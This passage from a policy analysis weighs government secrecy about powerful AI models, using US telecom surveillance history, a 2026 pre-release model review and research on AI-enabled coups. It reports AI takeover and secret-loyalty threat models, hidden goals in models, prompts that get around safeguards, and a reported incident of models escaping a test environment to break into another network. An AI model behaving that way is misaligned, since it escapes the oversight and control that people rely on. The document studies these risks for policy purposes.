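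Under the act, a judge had to dismiss a customer's lawsuit if the Attorney General certified that one of five conditions was met and substantial evidence supported the certification. One condition was that the company had not helped at all, and three others covered help given under a court order or under certain official certifications and directives. The fifth, written for the program that began in 2001, was that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and that officials had found it lawful. This condition gave the NSA's letters legal force. It did not require the Attorney General to have approved the activity, so even the letters of March 2004 could meet it. The act also stopped states from investigating the companies.

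A judge dismissed the main group of suits in June 2009. An appeals court agreed in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. The companies had paid for more than three years of litigation and suffered bad publicity, but they paid their customers no damages. Lower courts also dismissed a separate lawsuit against the NSA, partly because the evidence was secret, and that case ended in 2022.

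### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, is known for refusing to give the government its customers' phone records. In May 2006 a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, told reporters that the government had asked for the records in the autumn of 2001. According to the Sun Journal, the lawyer said that officials had offered neither a warrant nor approval from the surveillance court, and that Nacchio had concluded that the requests broke privacy law.

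In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, of insider trading for selling Qwest shares while he knew that the company might miss its revenue forecasts. In court documents reported in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), he claimed that he had refused an NSA request on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, and that Qwest had then lost government contracts. He said he had expected higher earnings because he was counting on those contracts. CBS News reported that every mention of the request's subject was blacked out in the documents, so outsiders could not check what the NSA had asked for.

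Prosecutors disputed the claim about lost contracts. Their filing showed that Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to the group that won a large NSA computer contract in July 2001. But emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) pointed out that prosecutors did not deny in the filing that the NSA had asked for something Qwest considered illegal.

If "Company E" in the leaked NSA draft is Qwest, as emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA* presumes, the draft gives a third version. In early 2002 the NSA asked Company E for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The chief executive agreed on February 11, and the company proposed ways to supply the records. Talks continued into 2003, after Nacchio had left Qwest, until the company's general counsel decided against helping. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Qwest had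 helped the FBI and the NSA monitor emails and text messages around the Games. Nacchio replied, in PressFrom's *Former NSA executive agency used blanket surveillance during 2002 Olympics* (2019), that he knew nothing about it but that officials could have worked with other executives without telling him.

These accounts agree that the NSA wanted Qwest's help and that someone at the company objected on legal grounds. The evidence that Nacchio himself made the decisive refusal is weaker, and his claim of retaliation remains unproven. The trial judge did not let him argue it. An appeals court held in 2008 that secret good news would not have excused his trades anyway, because an executive with important information that he cannot disclose must not trade. The full court upheld his conviction in 2009. If Company A were publicly traded, the same rule would bar executives who know about its model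 from buying shares while the model remained secret.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The government wanted the telephone companies' data and access to their cables. The companies had no secret capability of their own, and the NSA understood better than they did what it could learn from the records. The two officials Company A briefed, by contrast, know only what the company chose to tell them.

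The surveillance program was also the government's secret from the beginning. At the two companies that supplied records in bulk, the staff who handled them had security clearances and could not lawfully have described the work to an ordinary senator. Company A's staff are not yet under that legal restriction.

The 2008 immunity would also be a weak precedent for most of what Company A does. Congress protected companies that had helped the government at its written request. Company A chose on its own to build the model and use it for research, and a friendly letter from the NSA director after the January briefing would not make that work help for the government. The precedent would fit better if the NSA asked the company to run the model on intercepted messages, but the company would still depend on a future Congress to grant similar immunity.

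Company A might have more bargaining power than a telephone company. The NSA could run its program without Qwest because other companies carried so much of the country's traffic, but it might find no substitute for the strongest AI model. Such a company can insist on involving another branch. After the press disclosure in 2005, one telephone company told the NSA that it would rather supply its call records under a court order than at the president's request. The surveillance court issued the first such order on May 24, 2006.

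## The unpublished US review of frontier models in 2026

By August 2026 the White House had finished its rules for reviewing the largest AI developers' strongest models before release. It went over the rules with the companies but did not publish them. This put the companies in a similar position to the telephone companies after 2001, which held official letters about secret surveillance that almost nobody in Congress had seen. The 2026 review is the closest real case to Company A's. The main difference is that the secrecy mostly covered the officials' own procedures, and the public already knew about most of the models.

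### The April briefings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and briefed the administration before releasing the model more widely. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the same Thursday, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. They discussed their newest models, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several briefings with Senate and House committees that week and one with the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do.

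Committees in both chambers heard from OpenAI in the same week the White House did, which is strong evidence against the simple story that developers confide in the executive and keep Congress uninformed. In the two-audience example, by contrast, a company expecting costly rules would never tell Congress the truth in private. The companies may have had little left to hide because they had already announced the models. They may also have wanted help from Congress against Chinese copying.

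The briefings came after a public announcement, so they don't show that a company would tell a committee about a model it has not announced. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, and Axios described the April session as one of the first in which the AI companies had briefed lawmakers on the cyber threats from their new models. The House audience was also made up of aides. Some members of the committee attended a different briefing that month, on models with their safeguards broken, and Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind".

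### From a 90-day test to a 30-day one

The administration initially opposed AI safety rules, but Mythos Preview changed the discussion. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross, held two meetings about models like it, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use.

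By May 21 officials had drafted an executive order that gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. President Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop reported. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

### How the review works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyber operations, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order required them to consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director, so the official whom Company A briefed in January has a formal role in the process.

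After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models are covered. A developer can ask for this decision while a model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A developer can decline to take part in any of this.

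Suppose Company A wants banks and power companies to have a new model on October 1 and the public to have it on November 1. It could ask in August whether the model is covered, give the government access on September 1, and settle the list of partners during September. The government would get the model two months before the public, because the 30 days are counted back from the partners' release. The order does not require anyone to inform Congress at any step.

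The review might not cover Company A's January model. The test measures cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that automated AI research but was poor at hacking. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, and a model for internal use may never have one.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026), who runs research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, pointed out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. She accepted that classifying the test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She also wrote that the public could not get information through freedom of information requests. This overstates the problem, because an executive order cannot repeal FOIA. Congressional committees also keep their existing powers, but they have to start any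 inquiry themselves.

Congress cannot count on learning the details from a funding request either. In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on money already appropriated. The Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for the order's new clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair. Officials explained the atomic bomb project to a few legislators when existing accounts ran short. A seven-page set of rules and a testing programme inside existing agencies may never cost enough to exhaust existing accounts.

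Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of June 5 directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. But access is of limited use without people who can test the models well, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's deep cuts to agencies undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

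### The restrictions of June

On June 9 Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Unnamed sources told him that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the new order into effect. People inside the White House were also fighting over who should review models and how much of the work to make public. Gizmodo summarised the report in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

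Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated June 26, he supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. His examples were CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with the latest evaluation from May 1.

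Those examples suggest that the pause took less away from the public than the headlines implied. CAISI had published useful comparisons of Chinese and American models, but it had not named the unreleased American models it tested. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The pause would still matter to a legislator who had relied on CAISI for an independent measurement and now had only the developers' figures.

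On June 12 the Commerce Department used an export-control power to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators gave a detailed account in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

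The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. Ramkumar said in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could write prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The senators noted that the concern was later described as a narrow finding about such prompts. Anthropic and the department negotiated privately for 18 days. Mythos 5 returned for a defined set of trusted partners on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

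OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on June 26, after talks with the administration. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that the White House had asked the company to restrict the model to government-approved users.

These events make it harder to believe that the review is "voluntary". Ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used a different power to take two products off the market. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the national security publication Lawfare. A developer that saw this happen would have a reason to join the review and to avoid arguing with the administration in front of a committee.

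The June 12 order was a shallow secret from the start, because everyone who lost access knew that something had happened, and Congress could ask why. The negotiations were better hidden, since only the two sides knew what officials were demanding.

### Rules that the companies saw

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials were due to review the framework with companies the next day.

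Shortly before that meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details. Both accounts can be right if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had read a draft but not the final text. Either way, company staff, unlike the public, had a chance to object before the rules were settled.

The order classifies the test and the score that makes a model covered. It does not classify the framework, which is supposed to set out how a company asks for a decision, how the government protects a model while it has access, and who the trusted partners are. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but did not say why publication would do harm.

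The secrecy affected some companies more than others. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer that wasn't invited would have to decide whether to join a review whose terms neither it nor its lawyers could read. It would also be harder for it than for OpenAI to plan release dates and security arrangements.

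CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the framework's text was still unpublished on September 10. Officials went ahead with the reviews anyway, and by early October they had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources who spoke to Curi (2026) for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

### Letters from senators and advocates

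The five senators sent their letter on August 3, the day the White House announced that the framework was finished. They were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. They put nine questions to six officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Cairncross, and asked for answers within 30 days.

Some of the senators' questions were basic, such as which agencies and officials evaluate models and decide on restrictions, which laws they rely on, and how a company can challenge a decision. The senators also asked how officials record informal requests to change a model, which leave little trace. Their legal argument was that Congress had delegated the export-control power to the executive, so the executive should keep Congress fully informed about how it uses that power.

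Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and therefore one of the Gang of Eight. If the administration had explained the process to anyone in Congress, he would have been a likely choice. His signature suggests that it had not, but he may have known some of the answers and wanted them made public. The letter asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, which fits either explanation.

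Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the president on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, and ARI (2026), one of the two lead signatories, posted the text. The groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public, partly because members of Congress were writing their own AI rules and needed to see the administration's. They sent copies to the four party leaders in Congress.

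National security alone is a weak reason not to grant this last request, because the administration could have shown legislators the full text in a closed session, as Stimson did with a far more sensitive subject in 1944. Neither letter indicates that it offered to do so.

### The lawsuit and the 60 pages

In *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), dated August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the complete text of the framework and related records. It sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments, Cairncross's office and the White House science office.

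The organisation also asked the court for an urgent order. One reason it gave, in a memorandum by Protect Democracy (2026), was that the clearinghouse, known as GOLD EAGLE, depended on legal protections that would expire on September 30. Congress was debating the future of those protections while the programme's terms were not public. Josh Becker, a California state senator, was among those who filed statements supporting the request.

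The government responded with 132 pages by mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was surprised by the speed but wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". On September 15 the two sides filed a report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month.

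It did so in a letter of October 30, withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Agencies in FOIA cases often have to provide an index describing each record they withhold. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines them.

| What the government withheld | Length | Date | Its main reasons |
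|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, internal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 pages | May 24 | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

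Cairncross's office argued that releasing information could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". For the 28 messages, it added that the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to it. A company that entrusts its customer list to the government understandably wants to keep the list from competitors.

The case for withholding every line of the framework is weaker. A description of which attacks the NSA tests for could help an adversary, but it is hard to see how a deadline or an appeals procedure could. The government said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. It also relied on the FOIA exemption for classified information, although the White House official had spoken in August as if the framework were unclassified. That official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the framework later,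 which the rules allow even after a FOIA request if a senior official directs it.

The government pointed to the draft executive order as its record on legal authority. The review could still be lawful, since a president needs little authority to ask companies for voluntary help. But the review needs a firmer legal basis if a company that refuses can expect an export-control order.

The index of withheld records gives the framework's title, length and date. It also shows that officials were writing to companies about trusted partners on June 25, more than five weeks before they finished the framework. The next day, Mythos 5 became available again to trusted partners and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. The selection of partners therefore began before its rules were final, probably in response to those two cases.

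A judge in a FOIA case can read the withheld records privately and order the release of any part the government has no good reason to withhold. In the documents it reviewed in early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### Rival offices

Several executive offices shared responsibility for the review. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency design the framework in consultation with several other offices, including Cairncross's. In practice, his office received the customer lists, and Curi's sources said that the Commerce Department managed the reviews. An outsider trying to find out who had made a decision would have several offices to ask, and each could refer her to another.

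Policy differences made this worse. Curi reported in October that Bessent and Wiles worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the reviews. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the president, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon were wary of new regulation that might slow development or reduce competition. A month earlier, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) had described the Commerce Department and the White House science office as competing for influence over AI policy. A White House spokesperson called that "fake news" and said the president's team was working closely together.

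In the autumn the president set up a task force to bring the work together within 120 days, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became his AI "czar". Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, argued against writing fixed rules into law because they could quickly become obsolete. That is a reason to avoid a statute, but not to keep the current rules secret, since an agency can publish a rule and revise it a month later.

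The rivalry has had mixed effects on secrecy. Much of what the public knows about the reviews comes from unnamed officials and others who talked to reporters, and people who are losing an argument have more reason to talk. But the rivalry also encourages each side to control the testers. An example is the informal reporting to the White House that PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) described on November 8. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Test results used to go to a civilian department first, but the White House might now see them before the Commerce Secretary does.

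### Rules, test results and capabilities

The disclosure table for 2026 needs one column for what each recipient learned about the models and another for what they learned about the review. It also needs a row for the developers, because in this case officials disclosed information to them.

| Recipient | What it learned about the models | What it learned about the review | When | What it could do about it |
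|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House offices | Briefings from developers | Everything, having helped to write the rules | From spring | Publish or change the rules |
| NSA director | Results of the classified test, with early access to some models | The test and the threshold | From summer | Decide which models are covered |
| CAISI | Its own test results, some on unreleased models | Unclear | All year | Test models, report inside the executive |
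| Largest developers | Their own models | A draft, then a briefing | July and August | Comment, join or stay out, tell Congress what they are free to share |
| Congressional leaders | Public announcements at least | A copy of the coalition's letter, with no known briefing on the text | September | Demand the text, schedule a vote |
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings for staff of some committees | No known copy of the text | April for the briefings | Hold hearings, subpoena records |
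| Other members of Congress | Public announcements | The order and press reports | From June | Write letters, propose bills |
| Courts | Nothing beyond what is public | An index of 30 records | October | Read the records privately, order release |
| State governments | Public announcements | The order and press reports | From June | Pass their own laws, support lawsuits |
| The public | Announcements and developers' own test results | The order, then the index | From June | Sue, vote |

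The evidence for secrecy about the rules is by far the strongest, because the government has confirmed that the document exists and has refused to release it. In Pozen's terms, this is a shallow secret, which is why senators could ask about it and a nonprofit could sue.

The evidence on test results is mixed. The order classifies the government's main test. The claim that CAISI had to stop publishing comes from unnamed sources, though a Republican senator found it credible enough to act on. Developers continued to publish their own results. A legislator could therefore read what Anthropic had measured but had no public government figure to compare it with.

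None of these events shows officials and a developer hiding a capability from Congress for long. The April briefings suggest the opposite. The five senators' letter shows that Congress also knew about a serious failure in July, when OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into another company's network. But a closely kept secret would not lead to letters or lawsuits, so their absence is weak evidence that no hidden capability exists.

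The review creates short periods in which a capability can be secret from Congress. The government may use a covered model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it, and the partners may use it before the public does. During that time, the NSA, other officials and some of the developer's customers can know what an unreleased model does, and the order does not require anyone to tell a congressional committee. The 28 messages about trusted partners, spread over 12 weeks, show that officials had begun to decide which customers would be among the first to learn what a model can do.

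## What changes when only a few officials know

Officials who help choose a model's first outside users, as they did in 2026, gain some power over every company that wants to be chosen. Company A's two officials have an advantage over the rest of the government because nobody else there knows the model exists. The size of that advantage depends on whether they only know about the model, can also use it, or can act on its output without much help from others.

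### From knowing to using to acting

The chief of staff and the NSA director heard enough in January to make plans. The chief of staff could steer money towards data centres, or drop a retraining scheme for programmers because he expects the model to replace them. Members of Congress could question the new budget but would not know to ask about the real reason for it. If the chief of staff had misread the company's figures, labour economists in other departments could not correct him.

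Suppose that in March the company lets a few White House aides use the model. They can draft the case for a new policy in an afternoon, with answers to every likely objection, while a committee's staff would need weeks to reply. Normally the other side could buy the same tool, outside researchers would publish its mistakes, and competing suppliers might challenge the contract, but none of them can respond to a model they don't know exists. Secrecy also hurts the aides, because fewer people can catch the model's errors. Errors in John Yoo's legal advice on the secret surveillance program went uncorrected for the same reason.

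Carrying out a policy usually takes more people, such as lawyers to approve it and managers to run it. Any of them can stall, talk to a reporter or refuse, as Justice Department lawyers did in 2004. If a model does more of the work, officials need fewer such people, and a smaller group is less likely to leak. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, doubted that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed would automatically work at the speed of AI.

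### The argument in "AI-Enabled Coups"

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, examines the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to take control of a country. It names three risk factors. "Singular loyalty" means that AI systems obey one person rather than the law or an institution. "Secret loyalty" means that the people who rely on AI systems do not know whom the systems really serve. "Exclusive access" means that only a small group can use a capability.

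In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson explains why he worries about heads of state and company leaders in particular. Established democracies rarely suffer military coups, he said, but elected leaders in countries such as Venezuela and Hungary have gradually removed the checks on their power. Powerful AI could help such a leader outmanoeuvre opponents who lack similar systems. It could also replace officials and soldiers who would refuse an unlawful order. A head of state can do much of this openly by claiming that the government's AI systems ought to follow its head.

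Company leaders have exclusive access by default, because they have a new model before anyone else does. A head of state would have to intervene heavily in a developer's work to get the same access. But a company has no legal authority over agencies or an army. It would have to hide its influence in the systems it supplied, and a tester might discover it years later. Company A's private briefing therefore connects an official who has authority with a company that has access. The chief of staff doesn't get to use the model, but he learns whom to ask, with nobody present who might object.

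Davidson called it "a lot less clear" that a head of state could take power through exclusive access alone, unless one accepts what he described as the more sci-fi-like claims about superintelligent AI. He expected the leader to use that access mainly for advice on how to get loyal systems into government. He still ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important AI risk, after AI systems taking over by themselves, and thought extra work on coups might do more good because so few people study them.

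Stix and colleagues add that outsiders might not notice a company's growing power in time. A model could speed up AI research mainly by improving software, so outsiders would see no new data centre or unusual purchase of chips. Workers would have little leverage over a company that hardly needed them, and regulators might be too slow to keep up.

Power can also shift without anyone planning it. Stix and colleagues describe governments that come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations or advice, which gives whoever controls the AI influence over them. In Company A's case, dependence could begin with a single agency. If a committee had known about the agency's supplier, it might have insisted on a second one.

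### Effects short of a coup

Secret knowledge can change who governs without anyone breaking a law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America that still holds elections and is growing richer, but where a handful of people secretly decide foreign policy and investments and shape what voters believe. Two briefed officials could do this on a small scale by settling a policy on AI and jobs before anyone else knew there was a decision to make.

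The unpublished review of 2026 is a milder case, because people outside the government knew it existed and could at least argue about it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, noted that the review could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI.

The companies that take part in these discussions also gain, as Stan argued, and so can their customers. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), so the customers' advantage depended partly on officials. A bank with access can repair its software before a competitor without access knows what to repair.

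An early lead gained through secrecy may last after the secret is out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies or countries at the frontier could make a temporary advantage permanent, for example by buying up scarce minerals or by shaping regulation while they still have influence. Company A would be in a good position to shape regulation if the only officials who knew about its model depended on the company to explain it.

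The governing party could also gain an advantage in an election. If the chief of staff knows in August that the model will soon eliminate many call-centre jobs, the president can announce help for the affected towns while the challenger campaigns on last year's forecasts. If the party had access to the model, it might also use it to persuade voters. Speaking from memory, Davidson described an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI-written arguments ranked close to the top 1% for persuasiveness. Federal law bars most officials from using their positions to influence an election, but investigators can't enforce it against uses of AI they don't know about.

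### How well the argument holds up

The January briefing alone gives the officials very little of this power, because they cannot run the model. For the risk of a coup, who can use a model matters more than who has heard of it. Knowledge still matters, because a committee can't ask for equal access to a model, or object when the White House gets access, if it doesn't know the model exists.

Competition may also end the officials' advantage quickly. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post written the month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, argues that there is no good reason to expect other leading developers to stay far behind, because AI capabilities have always spread fast. But a rival's model ends that advantage only if someone outside the officials' circle can use it. If three developers each had a strong unreleased model and all briefed the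 same chief of staff, Congress would be no better informed.

A model that does AI research could also extend its owner's lead. In an example, Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, a threefold gain in efficiency. If an internal model triples that yearly gain, efficiency grows ninefold a year. The company then makes a normal year's progress in six months, because two threefold gains multiply to ninefold.

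If Company A improves ninefold a year and its rivals threefold, then in six months of secrecy Company A makes a year's worth of progress at the rivals' pace, while the rivals make half a year's. Its lead grows by one month for every month of secrecy. If the rivals also use AI for research and improve sixfold a year, the lead grows by only about a week each month, measured at their new pace. So the objection from competition is strong if several developers automate their research at about the same time, but weak if one does so well before the others.

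Officials trying to seize power unlawfully would also still need other people's help. Davidson said that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so their help would be very hard to get. He also expected armed forces to use hundreds of different AI systems, checked by contractors and security staff, so a company might never manage to control them all in secret. But he argued that as governments automate more of their work, fewer people will be in a position to refuse. He was most concerned about an automated military, which no country had when he spoke.

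Companies can also refuse. Anthropic and the Department of War (the Pentagon) clashed over the limits the company put on military use of its models. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning of how AI could concentrate power. Legislators and voters could take sides because the dispute was public. If Company A clashed with the NSA over a model nobody else knew about, nobody else could take its side.

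A would-be usurper also has to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, suggested that a company able to train secret loyalties into a model should worry that the model has hidden goals of its own. Even a 5% chance of this might deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced. He thought the company might have tests that its model could not cheat, and that a company willing to release the model would already have accepted most of the risk. He did agree that companies worried about hidden goals would be slower to put their AI in charge of everything. In the online discussion of the summary *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that someone who used AI to seize power would probably make it very easy for the AI to take that power for itself. This makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone, including the person behind it, but the danger can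 deter that person only if they believe it is real.

### What Mythos Preview changed

Much of the 2025 argument was about systems that did not yet exist. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* concludes that Mythos Preview made some routes to a coup more plausible. A small group could now disrupt important computer systems with less time and expertise, so it would need fewer accomplices.

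The post supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model to selected partners, because they could strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar, but its greater concern is who made that decision. A private company judged which infrastructure was important enough to protect and which organisations it could trust, without guidance from agreed rules or an elected body. The post calls this "an access-control problem" and considers it a more immediate danger than an AI system seizing power by itself.

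Within three months the White House had taken over part of the decision about who gets a capability and who goes without. That answers the complaint that a private company was deciding alone, but giving the executive branch this influence moves closer to what Davidson fears. The restrictions on the models were public, though, and neither *AI-Enabled Coups* nor the later post offers evidence that an official has used a frontier model to seize power. In November 2026 Forethought published *Paths to extreme power concentration* by Stefan Torges, which warns that unconstrained control of a powerful enough AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage.

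The danger may be greater outside the United States. A contributor to the discussion of *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* suggested that the most exposed countries might have weak governments, weak control over their armies and a few computer systems that everything depends on. The contributor was sure their governments would have no relationship with a frontier developer. No official in such a country hears about the model, so it has nobody like Company A's chief of staff.

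### Good reasons to tell few people

Secrecy can also protect the public. Company A might tell only two officials because it fears theft, because software makers need time to repair flaws the model has found, or because the news could start a race or a panic. The reason determines what needs to stay secret and for how long.

| Reason for telling few people | What has to stay secret | When the reason ends |
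|---|---|---|
| A foreign rival might steal the model | Its files, the research methods behind it and the security around it | When the rival has a similar model |
| Software makers need time to fix flaws | Details of flaws that attackers could still use | When users have installed the fixes, or when attackers can find the flaws themselves |
| News of the model might speed up a race | That the model exists and how strong it is | When the main rivals find out |
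| The public might panic | A danger that people cannot yet do anything about | When officials have a response ready |

A foreign intelligence service is less likely to go after a model it has never heard of, so it can be worth keeping even a model's existence secret. But the leading developers are already obvious targets, and a thief mainly needs the model's files, which no legislator has to see. Secrecy can also outlast this reason for it, as with VENONA, which the Soviet Union knew about before the CIA did. An October 2026 Forethought article argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a lead of a few months. If so, a stolen model would help China less than it might seem, because China could run fewer copies of it.

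The best-documented reason for secrecy is to allow time for repairs, because Anthropic acted on it. Anthropic warned that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. Suppose Company A's model finds 1,000 flaws and software makers fix 50 a week, finishing in 20 weeks. If a rival model that attackers can use appears after 26 weeks, secrecy has given the software makers enough time. If they fix only 20 a week, 480 flaws remain when the rival model appears. From then on, secrecy mainly hurts defenders who don't yet know what to fix.

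Repairing security flaws also requires telling people about them. Congress knew about Mythos Preview while Anthropic's partners worked on the flaws. A larger repair effort might need public money, which only Congress can provide. An intelligence agency may also want to leave a flaw open in a foreign network so that it can exploit it, and could then ask for more "repair time" without wanting the repairs.

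Fear of a race is the strongest reason to hide a model's existence. If China learned that Company A had automated most of its research, the Chinese government might spend heavily on a competing project, and Chinese developers might cut back on safety tests. However, rivals who hear only rumours may overestimate the American lead. Slowing a race might also require an arms control treaty, which two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve. Senators would struggle to prepare for a treaty if nobody told them why it was urgent.

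The risk of panic is a reason to briefly delay telling the public. If people heard that a model could break into common banking software, some of them might withdraw their savings before the banks could react. A few weeks might be enough to fix the software and prepare an explanation. Fear of job losses doesn't justify the same delay, because no fix is coming and secrecy only postpones a debate that voters are entitled to have.

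Each of these reasons is stronger against telling the public than against telling legislators in a closed session. Briefing a few members of Congress adds some risk of a leak, but does not by itself give a thief the files or cause a bank run. Excluding every legislator requires a further reason, such as evidence that a particular member cannot keep a secret.

### Delay and indefinite secrecy

Because these reasons are temporary, the secrecy they justify should be too. When officials delay disclosure, they set an end date in advance, and the information comes out then unless someone extends the delay. Indefinite secrecy lasts until someone acts to end it. Since busy officials tend to leave things as they are, indefinite secrecy can last much longer than a delay adopted for the same purpose.

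Suppose Company A's officials agree in January to tell Congress on June 1, by which time the banks should have fixed their software. They write the date down, and someone outside their group knows that something is due then. If they want more time, they have to explain why. If they had instead agreed to tell Congress "when it is safe", they would never have to explain a delay. Each official might expect another to raise the subject, or leave office without raising it.

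An expiry date on secrecy does little good if the people who want the secrecy can renew it by themselves. President Bush renewed his surveillance order more than 30 times before newspapers revealed part of the program. The expiry date did matter in 2004, when the Justice Department would not approve a renewal.

A delay can also end with an event, as long as the event is sure to happen and outsiders can recognise it. For example, the government's early access under the 2026 review ends when the company releases the model. But the company may never release a model that it keeps for its own research. An agreement to keep such a model secret until it goes on sale then has no definite end, even if everyone who agreed to it thought of it as a delay.

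How long the secret should be kept depends on what the model does in the meantime. A list of software flaws usually becomes less dangerous each month as software makers fix them. A model that speeds up research may move its owner further ahead each month, so legislators who hear about it in June have less time to respond and face a stronger company than if they had heard in January. If the two officials want six months for repairs, they could keep the flaws secret until then but tell congressional leaders about the research model immediately.

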